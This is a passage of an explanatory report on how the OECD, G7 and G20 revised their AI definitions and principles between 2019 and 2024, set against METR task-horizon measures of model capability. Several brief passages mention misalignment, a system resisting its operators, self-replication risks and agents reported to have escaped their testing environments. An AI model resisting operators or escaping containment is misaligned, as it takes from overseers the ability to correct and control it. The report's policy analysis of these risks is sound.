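# How intergovernmental bodies changed their picture of AI capabilities, 2019 to 2024

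## The bodies, their documents and what AI could do between 2019 and 2024

Between 2019 and 2024 governments wrote their first joint texts on artificial intelligence (AI) and later rewrote several of them, mostly through intergovernmental bodies, the organisations and forums in which states act together. Most of the texts contain principles or requests to governments and companies, but one, the European Union's AI Act, is law. All of them rest on assumptions about what AI can do and what could go wrong with it, and the technology changed a great deal while officials were drafting. In early 2019 the most talked-about language model could produce a page of passable prose after a few tries. By late 2024 models could work through hard problems in mathematics and programming step by step before they answered.

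### Who agrees the texts, and which of them bind

The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) has 38 member countries, most of them rich, and the European Union takes part in its work. Its governing Council adopts Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the OECD expects them to do their best to carry it out.

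The G7 and the G20 have no founding treaty and no permanent staff. The G7 brings together the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The G20 adds large emerging economies, among them China, India and Brazil. The country holding the chair that year runs the meetings, and officials negotiate a declaration for leaders or ministers to endorse. These declarations are not binding either.

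Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations. Its General Assembly passes resolutions, with or without a vote, and those on subjects like AI are only recommendations. The Secretary-General can also appoint a panel of experts, whose report commits only those who signed it. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has its own assembly of member states, which adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

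Unlike the other bodies, the EU can make law, a power its 27 member states have given it. The European Commission proposes a text, then the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers, amend and adopt it. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state.

Lawyers use the term "soft law" for agreed texts that are not legally binding. It can still matter, mainly because others copy it. In June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation the OECD had adopted a month earlier.

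Most soft law is drafted by consensus. A text passes when no participant objects, so any one government can hold up a phrase. Negotiators therefore look for wording everyone can accept, which tends to be general. A date or a probability gives a sceptical delegation something to strike out. This makes it hard to infer from these texts what officials believed. If a capability is missing from an agreed text, the drafters may not have known about it, or they may have known and failed to agree on how to describe it.

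Reaching consensus also takes time. An OECD committee agreed in May 2018 to convene experts, and a group of more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in mid-March, and the Council adopted it on 22 May. A year is quick for such bodies, but most of the expert work was over before OpenAI, the American company behind several of the systems described below, announced the first model in the timeline.

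### Where a text contains an assumption about capability

A capability assumption is a stated or implied claim in a document about what AI can do. It can appear in the definition of AI, the list of risks, or an explicit prediction.

Since November 2023 the OECD has defined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The OECD added the word "content" to make clear that its Recommendation on AI covers generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code. The word's absence in 2019 suggests that the drafters had in mind systems that sort, score and advise. It doesn't prove this, because a language model works by predicting the next word and could already have been read as covered by "predictions".

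Lists of risks are often more revealing, because people seldom warn against something they think impossible. In May 2024 the OECD added a passage on misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI". It also asked for mechanisms to override, repair or shut down systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour", which makes most sense if developers cannot fully predict what their systems will do. Lists of risks also reflect the news at the time ministers met, so a new entry may mean only that they had started to worry about something AI could already do.

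Explicit predictions are rare and mostly vague. The OECD states in the preamble to its Recommendation that AI is transforming societies and work and is "likely to increasingly do so in the future". This prediction has no date or measure, so nobody could show it to be right or wrong. The OECD also acknowledges there that future applications "may be hard to foresee".

National governments can be bolder because they don't need consensus with others. The British government's science advisers expect in *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) that by 2030 AI systems will likely work more autonomously and handle a broader range of professional tasks. This is close to a forecast, a statement of what will happen by a given date that can later be scored. Most of the document consists of five scenarios, which describe possible futures without giving probabilities, and the Office insists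 that they are not predictions. But the document's first key finding states flatly that AI capabilities will continue to increase.

### A yardstick for the whole period

Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. Within a few years, the best models score near the top of a benchmark, and it no longer separates them. Comparing a 2019 model with a 2024 model therefore requires a measure with a wider range. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, built one based on the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

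Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, nearly all to do with software. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out the one shell script in a list of four files. Some of the longest took eight hours, such as rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it ran thirty times faster. They used the times of people who succeeded, ran each model about eight times on each task, and fitted a curve to the results:

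p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes people. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. So h, which METR calls the time horizon, is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

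METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the group updates as it tests new models, warns that a two-hour horizon measures difficulty, and that a model may finish such a task much faster than a person would. The horizon also does not cover all two-hour work, because the tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the people METR timed were new to them, as a new hire would be. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, an hour on METR's scale is between three and twelve minutes for an insider. The tasks a model completes 80% of the time are also four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time.

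### The advances, 2019 to 2024

**GPT-2 (February 2019).** OpenAI trained this model only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reported that it could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little, without being trained for those tasks. It did them worse than specialised systems, but it was new for one general model to do them at all. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 got 63% right, against a previous record of 59% and more than 95% for people. Its prose could stay coherent for a page, but it sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics only about half the samples were reasonable.

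OpenAI at first held back the full GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to write fake news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. It also urged governments to start measuring how fast such systems were progressing. In May 2019, the month the OECD adopted its Recommendation, OpenAI published a mid-sized version of the model.

**May 2020: GPT-3.** GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. A user could now put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, and the model would continue the pattern without further training. One model could therefore draft, classify, translate and write simple code. In 2021, researchers at Stanford University named this kind of system a "foundation model", meaning a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks.

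GPT-3 also showed how much AI capabilities could improve through scale alone. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, which are single calculations on decimal numbers. A petaFLOP-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number a machine performs in a day at 10^15 a second. OpenAI's first GPT model took about one petaFLOP-day in 2018; GPT-3 took about 3,640, or roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. Governments later set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies, because a developer can estimate training compute before training is finished and before anyone knows what the model can do.

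ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. Developers had been able to use its underlying models, the GPT-3.5 family, since March of that year. ChatGPT let anybody question them and argue with their answers in ordinary language, through a free chat window. The advance was more in access than in ability. By mid-2024 about 200 million people were using it every week, according to the Government Office for Science. Its launch is an awkward marker for judging official texts, because a government that reacted to it in 2023 was reacting to technology that specialists had been able to try for months, and in a weaker form for years.

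GPT-4, released in March 2023, was much more capable than GPT-3.5. It passed professional exams that GPT-3.5 had failed, including a simulated American bar exam, and wrote usable short programs. One version could take in images as well as text. METR estimates GPT-4's time horizon at about five minutes, compared with 36 seconds for GPT-3.5.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The full version followed in December. The gain was largest on problems with several steps, where an early mistake spoils everything after it. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs by GPT-4 and o1. In 12 of 31 runs, GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. On a real software issue from METR's own work, o1's solutions averaged 0.875 out of 1, against 0.35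 for GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4. o1 scored zero on four of the five other tasks in that test.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, shows a clear acceleration on several measures that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. The measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a model on its own successes and failures. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

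The table compares METR's estimates. Current models far exceed those up to 2024. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR tested the closest models still available, since OpenAI had withdrawn the originals.

| Date | System | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5, the family behind ChatGPT | 36 seconds |
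| March 2023 | GPT-4 | about 5 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3, the successor to o1 | 110 minutes |
| February 2026 | Best public model | about 12 hours |

### Where things stand in late 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are still growing fast and getting harder to measure. METR's older tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models are further behind on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How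 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two leading models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

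## The OECD Recommendation on AI in its 2019, 2023 and 2024 versions

The OECD revised its 2019 Recommendation twice. In November 2023 its Council rewrote the definition of an AI system, which determines what the Recommendation covers. Lawmakers elsewhere have since copied the definition. On 3 May 2024 ministers revised the principles, which set out what governments and companies should do about AI systems.

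### Why the definition changed first

The Council set the timetable when it adopted the Recommendation in 2019, telling the committee in charge of digital policy to report within five years, by May 2024, on how governments were carrying it out. Delegates held their first session on a new definition on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee approved a draft on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. On 15 December the committee approved an explanatory memorandum on what each term in the definition means.

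ChatGPT therefore did not prompt the revision but very probably influenced it, since delegates did nearly all their drafting after ChatGPT's release. However, the dates alone don't show when anyone first proposed adding the word "content". The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter in its survey of the digital economy, acknowledges that the generative AI advances of late 2022 "took many by surprise", even though some researchers had expected them.

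Member countries decided to update the definition before the five-year report was ready. *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*, a post on the organisation's AI policy site, gives two reasons. One was technical accuracy, particularly about generative AI. The other was that the EU and Japan were working on their own rules, and the OECD wanted everyone to use the same definition. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act in 2023, and if it had settled on different wording, the OECD would have had little chance of changing it. According to the post, alignment would also strengthen the OECD's position in AI governance.

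### The definition, edit by edit

| Part of the definition | May 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system works towards | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| How it reaches an output | It "can" make one | It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Kinds of output | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
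| What the output may influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| How systems differ | In autonomy | In autonomy, and in adaptiveness after deployment |

The most important edit was the removal of "human-defined" from the description of objectives. In 2019 governments assumed that people decide what an AI system is for and tell it so. The OECD dropped the phrase because researchers agreed that a system can also have objectives nobody has written down. *What is AI?*, an OECD post that summarises and quotes the memorandum, lists four kinds of objective, which can overlap. A developer can program the objective directly, as in game-playing software. It can be implicit in rules, as when a driving system that stops at red lights avoids accidents without containing any statement of that aim. It can be implicit in training data, as when a language model learns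 to imitate human writing. And some systems learn what people want as they operate, such as a recommender that narrows down a user's tastes.

The OECD gives ChatGPT as an example of a system with implicit objectives. ChatGPT acquired them partly by imitating human-written text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. The new wording therefore covers systems that learn what to aim for, whereas the 2019 wording covered only systems that work towards an aim someone had set.

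The drafters state that when an objective comes from the training data, the engineer may not know what it is. Researchers call the resulting problem misalignment, a gap between what a system has learned to pursue and what its makers wanted. The 2019 definition could not describe such a gap because it covered only objectives that people had defined.

The memorandum goes further in its passage on autonomy. It states that a human always starts the process and that every objective can be traced back to that person, but adds that some systems "develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems". These statements are in tension, because the person who starts the process need not have chosen the steps in between, or even know about them. By 2026, the remark about setting objectives for other systems described an ordinary product, in which one AI agent splits up a job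 and hands the parts to others.

The word "infers" changes the definition less than it appears to. OECD staff added the phrase to stress the role of input, which may come from people or machines and may consist of rules as well as data. Their example is a program that recognises objects in photographs by passing the pixels through a neural network, in effect a long formula made mostly of additions and multiplications, to compute a label. In the memorandum, the drafters also use "infer" for the building stage, when developers derive the model from data. The word does not restrict the definition to systems that learn, because the OECD also counts systems that engineers build by hand from explicit rules and facts. It does extend the definition to systems that act on input from another machine.

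Adding "content" did not strictly widen the definition, since OECD staff describe content as a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions. The memorandum acknowledges that one can treat writing a text as a series of decisions about which word to put next, or of predictions about which word is likely. It still lists content separately because systems that generate it had become such an important class. This helps in practice because a minister reading the 2019 list would not have seen that it covered a machine that writes news stories without an explanation of next-word prediction.

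The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match other international texts. It also wanted to avoid implying that virtual environments aren't real, since they take actions from an AI system and send signals back to it. An AI system that operates only in a web browser can still do things that matter. The 2019 definition already covered virtual environments, so the edit did not widen its scope.

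Adaptiveness after deployment means that a system can keep changing after people start using it. The OECD's examples are speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice and a music service that learns a listener's taste, neither of which was new in 2023. The memorandum goes further and says that, through continued training, some systems may develop "new forms of inference not initially envisioned by their developers". It calls adaptation after release highly significant for regulators, because a safety check made at release may no longer hold after the system changes. A regulator would need assurances about all future versions under all the data they might encounter, which is far harder than checking a fixed system. Automatic testing at each update would ease the problem somewhat.

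This point about unforeseen abilities appears in a passage on systems that keep learning after release, but such abilities can arise without that learning. GPT-2's limited ability to translate and GPT-3's ability to handle new tasks both appeared without any training after release.

The OECD also stopped describing AI systems as "designed to" operate with varying levels of autonomy. The staff explain that readers might have pictured a single system whose autonomy goes up and down. The definition also no longer implies that a system has whatever level of autonomy its designers chose, though the staff do not mention this effect.

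### One chatbot under both wordings

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write a letter of complaint about a broken boiler. To bring the chatbot under the 2019 definition, a lawyer would have to show two things. The first is that its objectives are human-defined. The tenant's request meets that condition, and so does the training target of predicting the next word. But the chatbot's politeness, caution about legal claims and refusal of some requests come from examples and ratings, and its developers may never have written them down as objectives. The second is that its output is a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. A letter is none of these in ordinary speech, so the lawyer has to present it as several hundred predictions of the next word. The remaining conditions are easy to meet, since the letter may well influence the landlord and the definition allows low autonomy.

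The lawyer needs neither argument under the 2023 wording, because it allows implicit objectives and counts the letter as content. The chatbot infers how to write the letter from the tenant's prompt and, in the memorandum's wider sense of "infer", from its training data. It is hardly adaptive if the company leaves the model unchanged after release, and more adaptive if the company keeps training it on conversations.

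A chatbot that sends a letter to a landlord, reads the answer and books a plumber fits the 2019 definition better than one that only writes the letter, because it makes decisions that influence a physical environment. The definition described a machine that acts on its surroundings, so a machine that only writes fit it less easily.

Neither version of the definition includes a measure of ability, so a spam filter and the strongest models of 2026 both count as AI systems. The wording also doesn't distinguish a chatbot that books one plumber from one that manages a building for a month. The OECD intended this breadth. The memorandum covers both simple and complex systems, and the OECD expects governments to add narrower criteria for particular uses. It also left out the question of who is liable for harm, to avoid constraining national lawmakers.

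### How the definition spread

The revised definition is broad, which makes it easy for other bodies to share. The EU based the definition in its AI Act on it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, used it in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Negotiators finished the convention in mid-March 2024, and it opened for signature that September. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, calls it the first international treaty of its kind. Within a year, wording that OECD members had adopted in a non-binding recommendation was in a treaty that would bind the states that ratified it once it entered into force. The negotiators also used the OECD's new definition of an AI system's lifecycle, the stages from design to retirement, while that definition was still a proposal.

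The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the 2024 revision, also names Japan and the United States among the jurisdictions that were building the Recommendation's definitions into laws and rules. By then the Recommendation had 47 adherents: the 38 OECD members, the European Union, and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

Sharing the definition also makes it harder to change. If the OECD edited it again, its wording would differ from that of the AI Act and the convention until lawmakers and treaty parties amended those texts, and a treaty is much harder to amend than a recommendation. That may be one reason the OECD has since explained the definition rather than rewritten it.

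### The principles of May 2019 and May 2024

The OECD kept to its original schedule for revising the principles. It sent a questionnaire to government delegates in December 2023, and the committee approved a revised text on 4 April 2024. The OECD (2024) explained its reasons for the revision in a *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 24 April, and ministers adopted the revised text on 3 May.

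| Subject | May 2019 | May 2024 | Reason the OECD gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Systems should be safe under "foreseeable use or misuse" | Adds safeguards for use outside the intended purpose and for misuse, intentional or not | People can repurpose adaptable systems, for instance for cyber-attacks |
| False information | Not mentioned | Companies should address it, and mechanisms should "bolster information integrity" | Convincing synthetic content |
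| Human control | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | Adds mechanisms to override, repair or decommission systems safely | The debate about humans losing control of AI |
| Environment | "protecting natural environments" | Adds "environmental sustainability" | The issue had grown in importance; computing uses energy and water |
| Risks to manage | Privacy, digital security, safety, bias | Adds human rights, labour rights and intellectual property; bias becomes "harmful bias" | Policy concerns, including copyright disputes over generative AI |

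In 2019, governments had already asked that AI systems stay safe under foreseeable misuse. The 2024 revision added use outside the intended purpose, which reflects the arrival of general-purpose systems. A system built to score loan applications has one proper use and a short list of improper ones, but GPT-3 had no single purpose, and users could give it a new task in a sentence. When the developer cannot list what users will ask for, the word "foreseeable" does little to limit which uses are covered.

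The lifecycle definition shifted in a similar way. The 2019 version referred to model building, while the new one also includes adapting existing models to specific tasks, as most organisations that use foundation models do. The OECD's review describes the change as a simplification with no difference in substance, which is mostly true apart from this addition.

The clause on overriding and decommissioning AI systems is the clearest example of how a contested idea gets into a consensus text. In its report, the OECD ties the proposal to "discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted in November 2023. Ministers adopted milder wording, which refers to systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour" and does not mention loss of control. This wording covers a customer-service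 bot that insults people as well as a system that resists its operators, so a government that thinks the second case far-fetched could still agree to it. According to the OECD's post on the revision, the principles deal with tangible risks and the organisation handles hypothetical scenarios elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with what the report says about this clause.

To address false information, the OECD Recommendation on AI says that mechanisms to protect information integrity should exist where technically feasible and must respect freedom of expression. Both conditions are sensible, but together they leave a government or company free to do very little.

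One change reduced what adherents expected of AI actors. In 2019 they wanted people harmed by an AI decision to be able to challenge it using plain information on the factors and logic behind it. Since 2024 AI actors should supply that information "where feasible and useful". The OECD presented its edits to this principle as clarifications. It doesn't describe this one as a concession to large neural networks, whose reasoning nobody can state in a few plain sentences, though it may be one. In the same principle, ministers added that people should learn about a system's "capabilities and limitations", which matters more when a system's abilities are not obvious from its purpose.

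The environmental addition is the smallest, since the 2019 text already mentioned sustainable development and the protection of nature. The OECD was responding to the scale of computing behind AI, not to a new capability, and in the report it interprets the principle as supporting energy-efficient AI.

### Was the 2019 text still "fully relevant"?

The committee concluded that the principles "remain fully relevant" and that the Recommendation was "fit for purpose overall". In the same report, it proposed editing all ten principles and reworking the definitions of the lifecycle and of AI knowledge. It had already replaced the definition of an AI system, so only the original definitions of AI actors and stakeholders were left unchanged.

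Not all of these edits corrected shortcomings in the 2019 text. Some were editorial, such as moving the passages on traceability and risk management to the principle on accountability and changing "metrics" to "indicators". Others were political. Dozens of governments had started to regulate AI, so the OECD now asked them to keep their rules compatible. Only the edits on misinformation, use beyond the intended purpose, the means to shut a system down and intellectual property were made in response to new technology. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann presented the revision as a way for policymakers to keep pace with technology.

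The finding that the principles remain relevant is true but weak, because principles this general pass such a test almost automatically. No advance in AI could make fairness or accountability irrelevant. A harder test is whether a company that followed the 2019 text to the letter could have handled the problems of 2023. It would have managed privacy and bias, and probably some kinds of misuse, but it would have found no instructions on AI-written disinformation.

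The committee was also judging its own work, and it had little evidence. The Recommendation had 46 adherents at the time, but only 17 respondents answered the question about the greatest opportunities of generative AI, and seven answered the one about its greatest risks. Some respondents wanted the OECD to assess whether the principles fit frontier and foundation models, and one thought more work might be necessary on the risks of frontier systems. Several doubted that the principles were enough without regulation. The most common complaint was that governments found it difficult to turn the principles' general language into practical measures.

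The OECD's analysis of jobs was far more current than the text it was reviewing. It notes that automation had until recently threatened lower-skilled occupations most, and that generative AI, including GPT-4, had led people to question that assumption. It cites an estimate that language models could fully affect 33% of occupations and partly affect another 37%, but cautions that this research is at an early stage. If the estimate is even roughly right, it greatly changes who needs to prepare for AI. Yet the principle on labour gained only mentions of social protection for displaced workers and of better public services.

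### The November 2024 paper on future risks

The OECD dealt with hypothetical scenarios outside the Recommendation, in expert work that does not need governments' agreement. It published notes from a closed workshop (OECD, 2023) at which its secretariat asked leading AI technologists where the technology was going. The workshop was part of a wider OECD project on global existential risks. In April 2023 the OECD set up an Expert Group on AI Futures, which contributed to *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (OECD, 2024). That report appeared on 14 November 2024, six months after the revised principles.

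The paper lists ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy actions. The benefits are mostly familiar ones, such as faster science, higher productivity and better health care. *AI's potential futures*, a summary on the OECD's site, mentions estimates of a 1% to 7% rise in world GDP by 2033, and a speculative tenfold increase over several decades if someone builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. The range reflects how little economists agree, and it is too wide to plan with.

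Several of the risks have no counterpart in the principles. One is a race in which companies and countries put speed ahead of safety. Another is the concentration of power in a few companies and states, which some experts fear could lead to mass surveillance or authoritarian rule. The paper also lists governments' inability to keep up with the technology as a separate risk, soon after the OECD had to revise its own text.

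Misalignment now appears as a risk to society, whereas the 2023 memorandum addressed it only through its technical discussion of objectives. The OECD's example is a tool that screens job applications and repeats the discrimination it learned from past hiring. The OECD also warns of "possible catastrophic consequences" as AI becomes more autonomous. These risks differ greatly, because a biased hiring tool copies a human failing that anyone can find by checking its results, while the catastrophic cases involve systems that act on their own and that people cannot easily correct. The OECD links the two only through growing autonomy, and its summary gives no probability or date for either.

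The proposed actions also go further than the principles. The experts want governments to ban some uses of AI, settle who is liable when AI causes harm, cooperate on slowing competitive races, and consider long-term scenarios in which advanced AI pushes down wages and employment. The 47 adherents would not easily have agreed to any of these proposals, and the paper does not bind them. It is useful as evidence of the ideas circulating inside the OECD when governments settled on milder wording.

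### AI agents and the next review

The OECD has not revised the Recommendation since 2024, and its 2026 edition lists only the 2023 and 2024 changes. Since then, AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, have gone from experiments to everyday products. The OECD has addressed them in papers rather than by revising the Recommendation.

The main paper is the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published on 13 February 2026. It collects existing definitions of agents and compares them with the elements of the OECD's own definition. An OECD post about the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI, two terms that people tend to mix up. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy and uses tools as needed. Agentic AI usually means several coordinated agents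 that divide up a complex job and work on it for a long time with little supervision.

The comparison largely supported the definition. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account, all 18 sources mention objectives and outputs, and most mention autonomy. Only four mention data or input, which OECD staff had stressed in 2023. The paper also divides autonomy into four levels: systems that only recommend, systems that act once a person approves, systems that act unless a person steps in, and systems that act with no human involvement. The definition has no such scale and states only that autonomy varies.

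This method favours the existing text, because researchers who look for the elements of a definition in agents learn how well agents fit it but are less likely to notice what it lacks. *Mind the Gap*, a critical survey from March 2026, instead draws a definition of agentic AI from the technical documents of six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud. That definition includes planning, multi-step actions, tool use and work with other agents, all with minimal human intervention. By that standard, the definitions of public bodies, including the OECD's, are technically inaccurate.

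Much of this disagreement is about what a definition is for. If the definition only has to settle whether the Recommendation applies, the OECD's wording works, since any agent is plainly an AI system. The boiler example suggests that agents are an even easier case than chatbots. The critics have a better point about the principles. In 2024, ministers asked that people be able to override or decommission a system that misbehaves, but they did not address groups of agents that set one another's objectives over several days. In such a group, it may be unclear which system misbehaved or who should have been watching. The question was no longer hypothetical in December 2026, when the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* opened with recent incidents in which autonomous agents had escaped their testing environments.

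The OECD is still gathering evidence. Its *Agentic AI in organisations* (September 2026) draws on interviews with organisations in several regions about how they build, use and govern agents. Papers like this could inform another revision of the Recommendation, but the reporting schedule does not require one soon. The Council has asked for the next report within five years of the May 2024 revision, so by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that. The best models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours between the ministers' meeting of May 2024 and February 2026, more than three years before the next report is due.

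## The G7 and the G20 after a shared start in 2019

The G20 has its own copy of the OECD's 2019 principles. It did not update that copy when the OECD revised the original in May 2024, and six months later G20 leaders reaffirmed the old wording. The G7 did not change the principles either, but in 2023 it wrote a separate code of conduct for companies that build the most capable systems. The code asked them to look for dangers that neither group had mentioned in 2019, including AI models that copy themselves.

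### What the two groups assumed in 2018 and 2019

In June 2018, G7 leaders met at Charlevoix, Canada, and agreed on twelve commitments on AI. They expected AI to bring "new sources of economic growth" and to help feed a growing population, improve health and empower elderly people, according to the opening lines of the G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They did not describe what AI does, but came closest when they promised guidance on "human intervention in AI decision-making processes", which suggests software that makes decisions and a person who can step in. They worried about bias, privacy, security and jobs, and mentioned "potential misuse" without giving an example.

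The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 15 May 2019, a week before the OECD adopted its Recommendation. According to the *Chair's Summary*, AI technologies were "bringing about radical transformation of our societies and economies". The ministers' main concern was that inequality could grow if some people had no access to AI or if its development and use were biased. They discussed online hate speech, terrorist material and harassment under a separate heading, as a problem for social networks, although OpenAI had warned about machine-written fake news three months earlier.

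G20 ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached a set of AI principles to their statement, describing them as non-binding and "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI" (G20, 2019). Leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka three weeks later. The wording is almost identical to the OECD's, but the ministers supported only the five principles on trustworthy AI. They took note of the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a text without endorsing it.

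The ministers also left out the OECD's definition of an AI system. The G20 principles come closest to describing AI in a clause about challenging a "prediction, recommendation or decision", the three kinds of output in the OECD's 2019 definition. In the main statement, ministers grouped AI with 5G networks, internet-connected devices and blockchain as technologies that would raise productivity. They listed problems that many digital technologies cause: changes in the labour market, threats to privacy and security, ethical issues, and new digital divides between people with and without access to a technology.

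G7 leaders repeated the phrase about radical transformation at Biarritz, France, that August. Their *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019) added that AI could have "disparate effects" on the economy and privacy, and "implications for democracy", a phrase broad enough to cover machine-written propaganda and much else. The leaders of India and South Africa, which belong to the G20 but not the G7, also agreed to this text, so the two groups had much the same picture of AI at that point.

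The G20 reaffirmed its AI principles in 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, and attached examples of national policies that put them into practice. In their declaration, which appears in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, ministers listed "the functioning of critical systems" among the things AI might affect.

### From Hiroshima to the code of conduct, May to October 2023

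Japan oversaw both the common text, as G20 chair in 2019, and the G7's move beyond it, as G7 chair in 2023. The G7's leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. In their communiqué, quoted in Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), they recognised a need to "immediately take stock" of generative AI. They told ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI process, to discuss it by the end of the year. They suggested that it cover governance, intellectual property, transparency, responsible use, and the response to disinformation and foreign manipulation, all of which are relevant to a machine that produces text and pictures for the public.

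OECD staff then compiled members' answers to a questionnaire on generative AI. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* presents them as a "snapshot in time" of the first half of 2023. Members ranked disinformation as the top risk and privacy third, Canada's privacy commissioner said that October (openparliament.ca, 2023). The G7 digital ministers (2023), who endorsed the report on 7 September, also named transparency, intellectual property, fairness, and security and safety as shared concerns. They saw opportunities to raise productivity, promote innovation and entrepreneurship, improve health care and help with the climate crisis. Because there were so few respondents, the ranking shows what worried officials in rich democracies rather than which harms were most likely.

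In the same statement, ministers called a code of conduct "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and published ten draft principles for developers. Several were already specific, and included publishing what models can and cannot do, guarding against theft by insiders, and marking AI-generated content so that users can recognise it. On danger, the draft called only for "appropriate safety measures" and attention to "societal risks" before release, and it did not mention weapons, cyber attacks or self-replication.

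All three were in the final code less than eight weeks later. On 30 October, in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The ten draft principles had become eleven actions, with a new one on data quality, personal data and intellectual property. Negotiators had also added a list of seven risks to the action on testing.

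The questionnaire results do not account for this list, since members had ranked disinformation first and ministers did not single out the weapons risks in September. A likelier source is the voluntary commitments that the American government obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023, which have very similar wording on weapons, cyber attacks, tool use and self-replication. If so, the G7's account of what advanced AI might do came largely from the companies building it and the government that had negotiated with them.

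On 1 December ministers endorsed a wider package, which added principles for everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe it as the first AI policy package that the G7's democratic leaders had agreed on.

### The seven risks in the code

The code applies to "advanced AI systems", which the G7 defined as the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI. The definition is circular and contains no compute threshold or test of ability. It stays current as the technology changes, without the G7 having to update a number, but each developer has to decide for itself whether the code applies.

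The table compares the list with the G20 principles and the G7 texts of 2019.

| Risk in the October 2023 code | What the G7 asked developers to consider | Closest wording in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Systems lowering "barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" | None |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Systems helping people find and exploit vulnerabilities | "digital security", as a risk to manage |
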